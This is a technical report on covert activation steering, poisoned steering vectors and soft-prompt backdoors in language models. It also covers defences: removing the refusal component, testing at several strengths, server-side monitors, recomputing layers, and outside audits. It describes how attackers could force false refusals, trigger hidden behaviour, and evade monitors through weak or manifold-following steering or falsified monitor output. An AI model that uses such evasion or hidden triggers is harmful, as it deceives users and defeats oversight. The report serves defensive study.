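For the example vector (−1.5, 2) and r = (1, 0), v·r is −1.5, so v' = (0, 2). Harmful requests now stay at 3 on the first coordinate and the model refuses them. It still answers the soup request in Spanish. The same formula turns (1.5, 2) into (0, 2), so in principle it also removes a push towards false refusal.

The subtraction must apply to the vector and not to the model's activations, because erasing r from the activations would remove the model's own ability to refuse. The step also doesn't make sense for a vector meant to strengthen refusal, since it would delete the useful part.

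### How well removal works

Aidakhmetov and colleagues measured the defence by how much of the attack's effect it undid:

recovered = (poisoned rate − cleaned rate) / (poisoned rate − clean rate)

where each rate is the share of harmful requests the model answered. The average over the eight combinations was about 82%. In three of them, the cleaned vector was no worse than one that nobody had poisoned. The advertised property changed by at most 9 percentage points, and applying the step to honest vectors did almost nothing, so it costs little to use routinely.

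The same formula was much less effective on Li and colleagues' ordinary, unpoisoned vectors, removing only 15 to 25% of their average effect on jailbreak success. The two studies used different measures, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a gap. A more likely reason is that the poisoning targeted one direction, which the defence then removed, while ordinary vectors affect refusal in several ways.

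Li and colleagues suggest two ways a steering vector at right angles to one refusal direction could still affect refusal. Refusal may involve several directions, so the vector can overlap with others. Later layers can also rebuild a refusal component from a vector that had none when the server added it.

An attacker could aim at a different refusal direction from the one the operator removes. If the cosine between the two directions is 0.5, which is typical of Gemma 2 9B, the removal leaves √(1 − 0.5²), or about 87%, of the attacker's component in place. The operator could compute several refusal directions and remove them all, but this might also remove more of the wanted effect.

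The 82% figure therefore looks like a favourable case. It also comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters and measures harmful compliance. Neither study tested whether removal prevents false refusals.

### Testing at the strengths that will run

The geometric checks are quick filters, but operators should decide whether to load a vector by testing how it changes the model's behavior. Researchers who extract refusal directions already test them on both harmful and harmless prompts. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), for instance, scores each candidate vector by whether subtracting it makes a model answer harmful prompts and whether adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. An operator can run both tests on any vector, whatever its label.

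Harmless and harmful prompts need different scoring methods. *What Drives Representation Steering?* checks replies to harmless prompts for refusal phrases, but for harmful prompts it uses a separate model, LlamaGuard 2, to judge whether replies are unsafe. Phrase matching isn't enough for harmful prompts because a steered model may avoid every stock refusal phrase and still say nothing harmful. For harmless prompts, someone should also read a sample of replies, since phrase lists miss unusual refusals.

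A small test can't rule out a slight increase in refusals. If a steered model refuses none of 100 harmless prompts, it could still wrongly refuse close to 3% of such prompts, because a model with that rate has about a 5% chance (0.97^100) of refusing none of the 100. The operator should run the same prompts without steering to separate refusals caused by the vector from those the model makes anyway.

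The quality of the model's output needs a separate test. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a post by researchers who had studied steering's reliability, warns that steering vectors often make models significantly worse and that many studies don't measure this properly. It recommends running small versions of standard benchmarks and measuring perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts well-written text. The test should also include complete written answers, since multiple-choice scores can miss the damage.

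The test must also steer the same tokens as the live service. In most of their experiments, Aidakhmetov and colleagues steered only while the model read the prompt. When they also steered throughout the reply, Gemma's poisoned Spanish vector needed a strength of only 1.5, instead of 3, to produce 43% harmful compliance. Llama fell into repetitive loops at a strength of 2, which had worked well with prompt-only steering. A vector can therefore pass with one kind of steering and fail with the other at the same strength.

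Strength is the hardest setting to cover in testing. Hewitt trained one vector for four tasks, each at a different strength, so an operator who tested it at only one strength would find one task, such as writing with negative sentiment, and miss the other three.

The cosine can't reveal the difference. Multiplying v by a positive λ changes its length but not its direction, so

cosine(λv, r) = cosine(v, r)

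and all four settings give the same reading. Removing the refusal component has a similar weakness, because it assumes that the rest of the vector has nothing to do with refusal at any strength.

Hewitt trained his vector by gradient descent to behave this way. He does not claim that every direction is so irregular, and he was not studying refusal. It is unknown whether an attacker could make a similar vector from edited example texts. But an operator who receives a finished vector without the example texts usually can't tell how the supplier made it.

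A practical check is to test a steering vector at several strengths, including some above and below the planned one, and then let the server use only those that passed, because how a vector behaves at strengths 2 and 4 is only weak evidence about how it behaves at 3. Running 200 harmless and 100 harmful prompts at four settings (no steering, half the planned strength, the planned strength and one and a half times the planned strength) produces 1,200 replies, which a small model can generate quickly.

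Services that load more than one vector should also test every combination the server allows, because two vectors that each pass alone can have an unrelated effect when added together, as Hewitt's pair did.

### What can be checked in a soft prompt

A soft prompt is harder to inspect because it has no single direction to compare with r. Lester and colleagues tried reading the vocabulary entries nearest to a soft prompt's vectors, but these can mislead. In *Prompt Waywardness* (2021), Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues trained soft prompts for five classification tasks while forcing the nearest tokens to spell out unrelated text, including instructions for other tasks.

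On a test of movie reviews, the disguised prompts scored 91.9% on average, against 92.4% for undisguised ones, and their nearest tokens matched the chosen text almost perfectly. Khashabi and colleagues used GPT-2 models, which are small by current standards, but prompts were easier to disguise in larger models. They warned that attackers could hide a malicious prompt behind harmless words this way.

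Decoding to gibberish doesn't show that a soft prompt is malicious either. According to *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025), benign soft prompts also tend to lie far from every vocabulary entry and decode to nonsense.

Another way to check a soft prompt is to have the model describe it. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, copied a soft prompt's activations into a second run of the model, where the surrounding text prompted it to describe a task. For soft prompts that worked well, the descriptions were often accurate. The method also exposed unintended biases. Soft prompts trained on a dataset with known biases produced descriptions containing the biased words, and those descriptions were associated with biased predictions.

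Operators want to find this kind of hidden effect, but the method is fragile. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) found that it produced nonsense for most pairs of layers they copied between. They instead trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to translate soft prompts into words. Used as ordinary text prompts, the translations kept about 32% of the soft prompts' performance on average.

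A translation that loses two-thirds of the performance can easily lose a hidden instruction as well. The training also makes a hidden instruction harder to find, because Kongsomjit and colleagues trained the translator to produce each task's official description, so it learned to name the main task. Given a poisoned summarising prompt, it might well describe it as a prompt for summarising.

Behavioural tests can also fail, because a soft prompt can be made to take effect only when a trigger appears. *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024) describes learned vectors hidden in a republished model. When the trigger appeared, Llama 2 answered like a pirate in 99 of 100 responses. Tests without the trigger would miss this, and the operator has no way of knowing what the trigger is.

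An operator can still compare the model's refusals, written answers and activations with and without the soft prompt. If the prompt noticeably shifts activations on harmless requests along r, that is a reason to reject it, although nobody seems to have tested this check on a malicious soft prompt. None of these methods can show that a soft prompt from an untrusted supplier is safe, so it is safer to train a replacement on the operator's own examples. This takes little work, since Kongsomjit and colleagues used 450 examples for each of their general tasks and prompts of 20 vectors. If a written instruction works nearly as well, the operator can use that instead and read all of it.

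## Detecting steering on the server

Checks before loading can't catch a vector that someone adds later. An operator who can read the model's activations can also look for steering while the model runs. Steering may make activations unusually large, push them unusually far along a known direction, or produce internal signs of a refusal that the request doesn't warrant. It also makes a layer's recorded output differ from what the weights would compute.

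The first two signs are useful only when compared with a baseline record of normal activations, which may include some steering. Xiong and colleagues studied developers who steer their own models for ordinary purposes, such as getting replies in a fixed data format. An operator who does this should record the baseline with the approved vectors on, and record it again whenever the model or a vector changes.

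### Size and direction of the activations

The length of an activation is easy to monitor but reveals little. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a steering vector usually lies nearly at right angles to the activation it changes. Adding a vector of length 20 to an activation of length 100 then gives a length of

√(100² + 20²) ≈ 102

and a 2% change could easily disappear in normal variation. Some steering methods also restore the original length afterwards, as *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) explains, so a check on length alone would miss them.

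A better measure is the projection of the activation h onto a direction the operator cares about, such as the refusal direction r, scaled to length 1. The projection is h·r, and steering changes it by λ(v·r). Whether anyone can see that change depends on how much the projection normally varies. *Steering Awareness* works out the best possible detector for a known vector v, assuming that normal activations follow a bell curve. It computes the score

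s = vᵀΣ⁻¹(h' − μ)

Here h' is the observed activation, μ is the activation expected for that prompt, and Σ describes how activations normally vary. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which activations vary little. A steering vector is therefore hardest to detect when it points in a direction where activations vary a lot across ordinary prompts.

A monitor that flags any request whose projection is more than three standard deviations above average will flag about 0.13% of normal requests. It will catch 84% of steered requests if steering shifts the projection by four standard deviations, but only about 2% if the shift is one standard deviation.

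The monitor should track the spread of the projections as well as their average. One method that Xiong and colleagues tested sets the projection to a fixed value instead of adding a fixed amount. If that value is close to the normal average, the average hardly changes, but the spread at the steered layer falls almost to zero.

An operator who doesn't know which direction to watch can look for outlier activations. *Mitigating Manifold Departure* (2026) describes such a test for models that handle images as well as text. The test stores a set of normal activations and scores each new one by its average distance from its nearest stored neighbours. The operator sets the threshold by deciding what share of normal activations to flag. If that share is 0.1% and the test checks one activation per request, a service with 10 million requests a day would get 10,000 false alarms a day.

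Outlier tests work best against crude steering. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), ordinary steering moved the model's outputs far from their normal range, while steering along a path fitted to normal activations kept the outputs close to that range. An attack that used the second method would be much harder for an outlier test to detect.

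The available detection results are discouraging. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Is Leaking*, added small vectors to the activations of 11 models and tried five detectors. The best had an AUC of 0.56, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But these vectors were meant to carry hidden information and barely changed the models' output, so a vector strong enough to cause refusals may be easier to detect.

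### Why the monitor must look at small groups

Averaging over many requests makes small shifts visible. Suppose projections have a standard deviation of 1 and always-on steering shifts them all by 1. One request tells the operator almost nothing, but the average of 50 independent requests has a standard error of

1/√50 ≈ 0.14

so a shift of 1 moves it by about seven standard errors. That is far too much to be chance.

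Conditional steering defeats this test. If someone steers 1 request in 3,000, close to the share of traffic that Anthropic estimated for its hidden safeguard, the average over all requests moves by only 0.0003. If f is the share of requests steered, the number needed to move the average by three standard errors is

n = 9/f²

| Share of requests steered | Requests needed |
|---|---|
| All | 9 |
| Half | 36 |
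| 1 in 10 | 900 |
| 1 in 100 | 90,000 |
| 1 in 3,000 | 81 million |

Collecting 81 million requests takes eight days at 10 million a day. Over that time, ordinary changes in what people ask about would move the average by much more than 0.0003.

The operator must therefore monitor each topic and each user separately. If the attack steers every request on one topic and no others, the average for that topic shifts by the full 1. Fifty such requests would arrive in about 22 minutes, and the operator would again see a shift of seven standard errors.

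Splitting the traffic into groups creates more chances for false alarms. With 10,000 groups and a threshold of three standard errors, about 13 groups would set off an alarm by chance in every round of checks. Raising the threshold to five standard errors nearly eliminates these alarms, and a fully steered group of 50 requests would still cross it about 98% of the time.

Each group needs its own baseline, because questions about drug doses normally lie closer to refusal than questions about soup. The requests must also be reasonably independent, so 50 messages from one conversation provide much less evidence than 50 conversations. Someone who starts five conversations a week would need ten weeks to provide enough data, which leaves occasional users poorly protected. An attacker could also choose a condition that none of the operator's groups matches.

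### Predicting a refusal before it appears

A probe can predict a refusal before the model has produced any text. Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Before Decoding*, trained probes for every layer of three open models with 3 billion to 27 billion parameters. They used 4,982 prompts of the kind that models refuse and 5,000 ordinary ones. The simpler of their two kinds of probe reads the activation h at the last token of the prompt and computes

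probability of refusal = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w and b are numbers set in training. To stop the probes from relying on style, the researchers had another model rewrite harmful requests in the style of harmless ones, and the reverse. They also kept similar prompts from appearing in both the training and test sets.

The best probe in the first half of each model classified more than 99% of the test prompts correctly. In Llama 3.2 3B, that probe was at layer 10 of 28. These accuracies are slightly inflated because Collu and colleagues picked the best layer using the same test prompts, as they acknowledge.

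The probes were not tested on steered models, and their accuracy may not carry over. The labels describe the kind of prompt, not the models' replies. Probes at the first layer scored about 89%, which suggests that the words of a prompt reveal much of its label. A probe might therefore be detecting harmful requests rather than upcoming refusals. Such a probe could miss a model being steered to refuse a harmless request, which is the case the operator needs it to catch. The operator should test any probe on harmless requests under deliberate steering, on a separate machine.

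One remedy might be to train a second probe for harmfulness and look for the mismatch described earlier, where a request scores high for refusal but low for harmfulness. Nobody appears to have tested this as a way to detect steering.

A probe can't detect steering applied at a later layer. If a probe at an early layer predicts that the model will answer, but the model refuses, something after that layer may have changed the outcome. Comparing the prediction with the response takes little extra work, since the server already has both.

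When steering is rare, many of a probe's alarms will be false, as with Anthropic's detector. Collu and colleagues give overall accuracy but no separate false alarm rate. If that rate were 0.5%, and 1 in 3,000 of 3 million harmless requests were steered, a probe that caught every steered request would raise 1,000 true alarms and about 15,000 false ones. The probe is more useful for comparing refusal scores between groups. It can't detect silent degradation or disengagement, which would need probes trained on examples of those.

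### Recomputing a layer to find what the weights did not produce

Recomputation can reveal steering in a single request, even when the steered activation looks normal. A layer's output is h + a + m, and the weights fully determine a and m once the layer's inputs are known. An operator who has recorded the inputs for every token can therefore run the layer again and compute

mismatch = recorded output − recomputed output

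Suppose the activation for the soup request enters a layer at (1.0, 0.6) and the weights add (0.2, 0.3), so the output should be (1.2, 0.9). If the recorded output is (2.2, 0.9), the mismatch is (1, 0), which is the steering vector multiplied by its strength. The operator then knows that somebody steered the request, at which layer, and what they added. The attacker could not hide the change by restoring the activation's length or keeping it within the normal range.

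The mismatch is rarely zero even without steering, because rounding differs between machines and between runs. In *DiFR* (2025), repeating a model's computation reproduced more than 98% of its tokens, but not all. The operator therefore needs a tolerance, and can set it by recomputing requests known to be clean. Recomputing each layer from its recorded input keeps the tolerance small, because rounding errors can't build up across layers.

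The comparison must also cover the model's input and output. A soft prompt causes no mismatch between layers, because the layers process it correctly, so the operator has to look up the embeddings for the text in the request log and confirm that the first layer received them. The operator also has to recompute the token probabilities, in case someone altered the final activation after it was recorded.

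Several research systems use this kind of check, although none appears to have published error rates for steering vectors. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) records activations between blocks of layers, then reruns a chosen block inside protected hardware, which is designed to keep the machine's owner from tampering with the computation. *TensorCommitments* (2026) also recomputes selected layers. According to the paper, checking only the last layer misses some changes to earlier layers, such as added noise, when the final activations stay nearly the same.

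Storage limits how much an operator can check later. *TOPLOC* (2025) calculates that the activations from Llama 3.1 70B's last layer would fill 6.7 terabytes for 100,000 requests of 4,096 tokens. Keeping all 80 layers would take more than 500 terabytes. It is more practical to recompute a random sample of requests immediately and delete the activations.

A small sample can still catch rare steering. If a service handles 10 million requests a day and someone steers 1 in 3,000, auditing 1% of requests would cover about 33 steered ones. Recomputing every layer should expose all of them. If the operator recomputes only 4 of the 80 layers for each request, the chance of including the steered layer is 5% each time, and the chance of catching at least one steered request in a day is

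1 − 0.95^33 ≈ 82%

Checking a sample of layers works only if the attacker can't predict which layers will be checked, so *AttestLLM* (2025), a system for checking models on users' own devices, picks them at random inside protected hardware.

### Embeddings that match no word

If a service accepts prompt embeddings, the server can compare each vector with the model's embedding table. Vectors that a customer converted from text in advance will match rows of the table, apart from rounding. Vectors produced by optimisation generally won't, according to the survey *LLM Security* (2025).

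If customers only need to send converted text, the server can reject any embedding that doesn't match a row of the embedding table, with almost no false alarms. Customers who use embeddings built for a specialised field need a looser rule, such as a maximum distance from the nearest row, but that distance is hard to choose. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, found that the space around many tokens is irregular, so a limit that suits one token may not suit another. There seem to be no published error rates for detectors of abnormal embeddings.

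*Embedding Poisoning* (2025) suggests replacing each suspicious vector with the nearest token's embedding, but does not measure how well this works. Replacing the vectors should be safer than only reading the nearest tokens, which can look harmless even when the vectors are harmful. After the replacement, the model receives only those tokens' embeddings, not the original vectors. However, this would also destroy a legitimate soft prompt.

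### Asking the model whether someone is steering it

Some models can occasionally report that someone has altered their activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published in 2025) tested this in Claude models. Lindsey made vectors for 50 randomly chosen words by taking the activations for each word and subtracting the average activations for other words. He told the models that he might use such a vector to inject a "thought", and asked whether they detected one. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent and reported an injection before naming the right concept.

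Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. None of the production models reported an injection in 100 trials without one, though that is too few to rule out occasional false alarms. To check whether the vectors simply made the model say yes, Lindsey also asked it unrelated questions, and the vectors did not increase its yes answers.

Two of his other results matter more for a live service. When he asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the vector. The vector's strength also had to fall within a narrow range. Models often missed weak vectors, while strong ones made them talk about the concept or produce nonsense instead of reporting the vector.

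A model's activations may contain signs of steering that don't appear in its reply. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model normally denied any injection, but when they converted the activations at intermediate layers into token probabilities, they found clear signs that it had detected the injection. These signs faded in the last layers. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. An operator with access to activations might therefore detect steering more reliably by reading the intermediate layers than by relying on the model's reply.

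Training a model to refuse also seems to suppress these reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested 500 concepts on Google's Gemma 3 27B. Removing the refusal direction raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Adding the direction might therefore lower detection, so an attack that causes false refusals could also stop the model from reporting the injection, though the study did not test this.

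### Training models to report steering

Training makes these reports much more reliable. *Steering Awareness* describes training seven open models, from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, using LoRA adapters and vectors for 500 concepts. The examples included clean activations and random noise, so that the models would learn not to report an injected concept when there was none. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, then detected 95.5% of injections for 121 new concepts, up from 7.9% before training, and correctly named 71.2% of the concepts. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, reached 43.3%. None of the models raised a false alarm on clean inputs.

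*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a smaller change, a single vector trained on 400 concepts and added permanently inside the model. It raised detection by about 75 percentage points on 100 other concepts, without false alarms. This vector is itself a form of steering, so the operator would have to list it among the approved ones.

| Study | Model | Concepts tested | Detection | False alarms |
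|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | 50 | About 20%, including naming the concept | 0 in 100 trials |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen 32B | 9 in the test of naming concepts | 0.3%, or 39.9% with a document about introspection | Up 0.6 points with the document |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B | 500 | 10.8%, or 63.8% without the refusal direction | 0%, or 7.3% without the refusal direction |
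| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, with a trained vector | Gemma 3 27B | 100 not used in training | Up about 75 points | 0% |
| *Steering Awareness* | Qwen 2.5 32B | 121 not used in training | 95.5% | 0% |

The high detection rates apply to vectors like those used in training. *Steering Awareness* also tested Gemma 2 9B on vectors made by other methods. The model detected at least 64% of those that pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors, but 9% or fewer of the rest, even at the same length. Detection was also close to zero at low strengths. An attacker could therefore avoid detection by making the vector differently or steering weakly. None of these studies appears to have tested whether a model reports a vector that causes refusals or worse answers.

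Training models to detect steering did not make them more resistant to it. *Steering Awareness* reports results for five models on 150 factual questions, with vectors that pushed each model towards a particular wrong answer. All five gave that answer more often after the training, and in Gemma 2 9B the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. Strong steering often made the untrained models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. That would make the degradation harder for a user to notice.

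The training also made the models worse in other ways. Afterwards, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests even without steering, up from 1%. Gemma 2 9B's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Running the adapter at 90% strength preserved detection but raised the score to only 33.2%. An operator shouldn't accept such losses in the model that serves customers.

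Operators might be able to load the adapter only for test requests, which would go through the same server and steering code as real ones. Each test would need to include the topics or accounts that an attacker might target, because otherwise conditional steering would not switch on. Training the model to answer correctly despite steering is a separate problem.

### Who controls the monitor

Whoever controls the server can switch off any of these monitors or falsify their output. They can attach the steering code after the point where the monitor reads, send activations from an unsteered copy of the model to the monitor, or edit the log of alarms. They could also steer the model towards answering "no" when someone asks whether it is being steered.

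The monitors are therefore useful mainly to an operator who runs the server honestly and worries about a poisoned file, an outside attacker or a single employee. To guard against the employee, a separate team should run the monitor, choose the random samples, and keep the approved weights used for recomputation on a machine that the server's administrators can't change. *Embedding Poisoning* also recommends looking for malicious hooks. An operator can do this by comparing the hooks attached to the running model with an approved list, but an administrator who can alter the server software can falsify that list too.

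An operator who rents hardware is less able to detect steering, because the host can alter both the model and the monitor. Protected hardware helps if the operator trusts its manufacturer and the hardware's check covers the computation that produced the answer. Users are least able to detect steering because they see neither the activations nor the alarms, so they need checks that don't depend on trusting the server.

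## Checking from outside that the promised model is being served

Users and customers can't see a service's activations or logs, so they want other evidence of inference integrity, meaning that answers come from the declared model under the declared settings. How much they can check depends on what the provider gives them, which ranges from only the output text to signed records of what ran on the server.

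Researchers built most of these checks to catch providers who save money by serving a smaller or compressed model. Compression, or quantization, stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, which makes the model cheaper to run and slightly changes its answers. None of the studies appears to report error rates for activation steering, so their results are only a rough guide to how well the checks would detect steering.

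### Scoring repeated test prompts

Anyone who can send text to an assistant can give it similar tasks regularly and keep score. The tasks should have results that are easy to mark, such as code that must pass a set of tests. Suppose the assistant normally completes 80% of them, and a customer wants to notice a fall to 70%. For a two-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the number of trials needed in each arm (the baseline and the later test) is

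n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 comes from the false alarm rate and the 0.84 from the chance of detection. A customer who already has thousands of baseline results needs only about 140 new trials. Detecting a smaller loss takes many more trials, about 1,090 per arm for a fall from 80% to 75%. A customer who runs the test every week should expect two or three false alarms a year and repeat the test before accusing anyone.

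Public benchmarks are a poor way to check which model a provider is serving. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared models with compressed copies of themselves. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU and its compressed copy scored 77.8%. Few customers could afford enough queries to detect a gap that small. A dishonest provider can also recognise well-known questions and send them to the genuine model. Customers can avoid this by using private tasks drawn from their own work and changing them often. They also need to fix the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, or the provider can blame a low score on a different temperature.

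The method also needs a baseline taken when nobody was degrading the answers. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with its hidden safeguard already in place, so a customer in an affected field could have compared it only with other models.

### When steering affects only some requests

Anthropic estimated that its safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic. If that is the share of ordinary requests affected, the chance that a random sample of n requests includes at least one is

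1 − (1 − 0.0003)^n

If 0.03% of requests are steered, the chance of sampling at least one degraded answer reaches 95% at about 10,000 requests. On average, that sample would contain three degraded answers, and the customer would have no way to tell which they were. Scoring the whole sample would not help. If steering cuts success from 80% to 70% on those requests, the overall rate falls by only 0.003 percentage points, and by the formula for trials per arm, detecting that drop would take about 2.8 billion trials in each arm.

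A customer who knows which topic is affected again needs only 290 trials per arm. Customers should therefore test the topics on which someone might have a reason to degrade their answers. Testing 20 topics takes 5,800 trials per arm, which is practical for a company but not for most individuals.

Steering that depends on the user can defeat both random sampling and topic tests. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, describe a dishonest provider with the formula

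served answers = (1 − q) × declared model + q × altered model

Here q is the probability that a request goes to the altered model, and it may depend on the prompt and on the user's history. For steering, the altered model is the promised model with a vector added. If the server steers only one customer, q is zero for everyone else. An auditor with a new account could send ten million random requests, or 290 on the right topic, and find nothing wrong.

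*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) describes a subtler version in which the steering strength λ varies with how receptive each user seems. The paper presents this as technically feasible but gives no evidence that any major provider does it.

The targeted customer is better placed than the auditor, because tests from that account reach the altered model. A customer without an old baseline can send the same 290 tasks from their own account and from one with no visible connection to it, then compare the results. Camargo also suggests varying the language, location, account state and conversation history. The comparison fails if the second account also meets the condition that triggers steering, or if the server detects the tests and stops steering while they run.

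### Comparing whole distributions of answers

Scoring discards most of what an answer contains. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead compared the wording of answers from a service with answers from a trusted copy of the model. Their similarity measure counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. The test then computes

distance = (similarity within the reference answers) + (similarity within the service's answers) − 2 × (similarity between the two groups)

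Suppose that, on average, two reference answers match at 12 positions, two of the service's answers also match at 12, and a reference answer matches a service answer at 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To test whether chance could explain this, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and counts how often the distance is at least 6.

The test detected compressed and watermarked models with a median power of 77.4% at a 5% false alarm rate, using 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model) offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than $1.

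They also found that fine-tuning a model on code changed its continuations of Wikipedia text enough for the test to detect. Retraining tends to leave traces on unrelated subjects, so an auditor has a fair chance of finding it with arbitrary prompts. Conditional steering leaves no such traces, because the server runs the original model unchanged whenever the condition is not met.

Cai and colleagues found the test much weaker at detecting 8-bit compression. On smaller models, its power stayed below 20%. On larger ones, a provider who sent only 20% of requests to the compressed copy reduced the test's power to about the false alarm rate. Steering strong enough to cause refusals would probably change the wording much more than compression does, but mixing in unsteered answers would hide the steering the same way.

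Zhu and colleagues designed their test to be harder to recognise and evade. The auditor sends the service ordinary prompts from real users, each only once. The auditor then generates many answers to each prompt on a trusted copy of the model, scores all the answers by how predictable their tokens are, and finds where the service's answer ranks. An answer that scores above 37 of 100 reference answers has a rank of 0.37. If the two models are the same, the ranks from many prompts spread evenly between 0 and 1, whereas an altered model makes them bunch up.

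This test detected changes more often than Gao and colleagues' method did with the same number of requests. The changes included hidden system prompts that encouraged the model to comply with jailbreaks. Such prompts are closer to steering than compression is. Because the test needs only one answer per prompt, a customer could also apply it to requests they have already made, including those that met a hidden condition. The customer would need the settings that the service used and a trusted copy of the model.

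Methods from 2026 are cheaper, but most of them look for a different model rather than a steered one:

- *KBF* (2026) builds a fingerprint from the limits of what a model knows, to catch resellers who substitute cheaper models. It detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money and raised no alarm on 16 honest controls. So few controls are still consistent with a false alarm rate of up to about 17%. A steered model may know the same facts as before and pass.
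- *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares one-token answers to everyday questions and needs at most a few hundred output tokens per audit. The auditor picks fresh paraphrases each time, so that a provider can't prepare for particular questions.
- *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for prompts on which two next tokens are almost equally likely, because a slight change in the model can then change which one it outputs. This detects small changes over time at about a thirtieth of the cost of the next-best method that sees only text.

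When the weights are secret, the auditor has to use a trusted endpoint as the reference, usually the developer's own. Comparing against it can expose a dishonest reseller, but if the developer is steering the model, the reference may be steered too.

### Watching token probabilities

Some services return the probabilities of the likeliest tokens along with the text. These show small changes that would rarely alter the token the server picks. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a service the single letter "x", ask for one token back and record the logarithms of the probabilities. Since these values fluctuate from one request to the next, they average them over several requests at each of two times and compute

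S = average over tokens of |earlier mean − later mean|

They tested this on 290 altered versions of five open models, with changes ranging from drastic ones to a single step of fine-tuning. The results below include the cost of checking one service every hour for a year.

| Method | AUC (1 is perfect) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 | $332 |
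| Gao and colleagues' test | 0.670 | $146 |

All three methods had difficulty with LoRA adapters. One step of LoRA training moved the weights of a small Qwen model about 3,000 times less than one step of full fine-tuning. Weak steering might be just as hard to detect, although the size of a weight change is only a rough guide to how detectable it is.

A steering vector that is always on should affect the answer to the prompt "x", but one that acts only on questions about chip design should not. To look for this narrower kind of steering, the customer can monitor the answers to short prompts on the subjects that matter. At the prices Chauvin and colleagues used, checking 100 prompts every hour, each 20 tokens long, would cost about $63 a year. The method checks only the first token of each answer, so it would still miss steering that starts later.

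Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 live endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at seven providers. They could not confirm the causes. Of the four providers they asked about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

The main obstacle is access to token probabilities. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. A provider can also stop returning them, or return the expected values only for prompts it recognises as tests.

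### Why a changed output does not reveal its cause

Camargo proves a simple result about any check that sees only outputs. Suppose the declared model starts an answer with "Sorry" 10% of the time, and the service does so 55% of the time. Someone could produce this by adding

ln(0.55 / 0.10) ≈ 1.70

to the model's score for "Sorry" and ln(0.45 / 0.90) ≈ −0.69 to the scores of all other tokens. A different model, with no intervention at all, could have exactly the same probabilities. The same construction works for any set of answers that the declared model could have given, so no number of samples can distinguish the two explanations. Camargo extends the point informally to activation steering and hidden prompts.

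Innocent causes are common too. *DiFR* describes a bug at Anthropic that degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone noticed. In 2025, xAI's assistant Grok ran with altered instructions on the social network X three times. According to Chauvin and colleagues, xAI blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a faulty update for the third. Outsiders could see the odd behaviour but had to rely on xAI to explain it. A customer with a significant test result has good reason to question the provider, but not to accuse it of steering.

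### Recomputing answers on a trusted copy

A customer who has the model's weights can check an answer directly. A server usually picks each token by adding random numbers to the model's scores and taking the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so anyone who knows the seed can reproduce them. In the token-checking method of *DiFR*, the checker runs the prompt and the service's answer through a trusted copy of the model. At each position, the checker then computes

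gap = (highest total on the trusted copy) − (total for the token the service returned)

The gap is zero when the tokens agree. If the trusted copy gives "Sure" a total of 5.1 and "Sorry" 3.4, but the service returns "Sorry", the gap is 1.7. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average for honest servers, where rounding causes a few small gaps.

The method distinguished 4-bit compression from honest operation with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's intermediate results less precisely, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The method also caught a simulated fault that picked 1% of tokens almost at random, although on one model this required a different way of combining the gaps. Steering should also produce gaps, because it changes the scores from which the server picks tokens. A forced refusal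 would probably be detectable in the first few words, while a slight loss of quality would probably be detectable only over many answers.

Recomputation also works against conditional steering, because the customer can check the answers they actually received, regardless of what triggered the steering or whether an auditor would have triggered it. The customer needs the seed, the sampling settings and the exact prompt, including any instructions the operator added.

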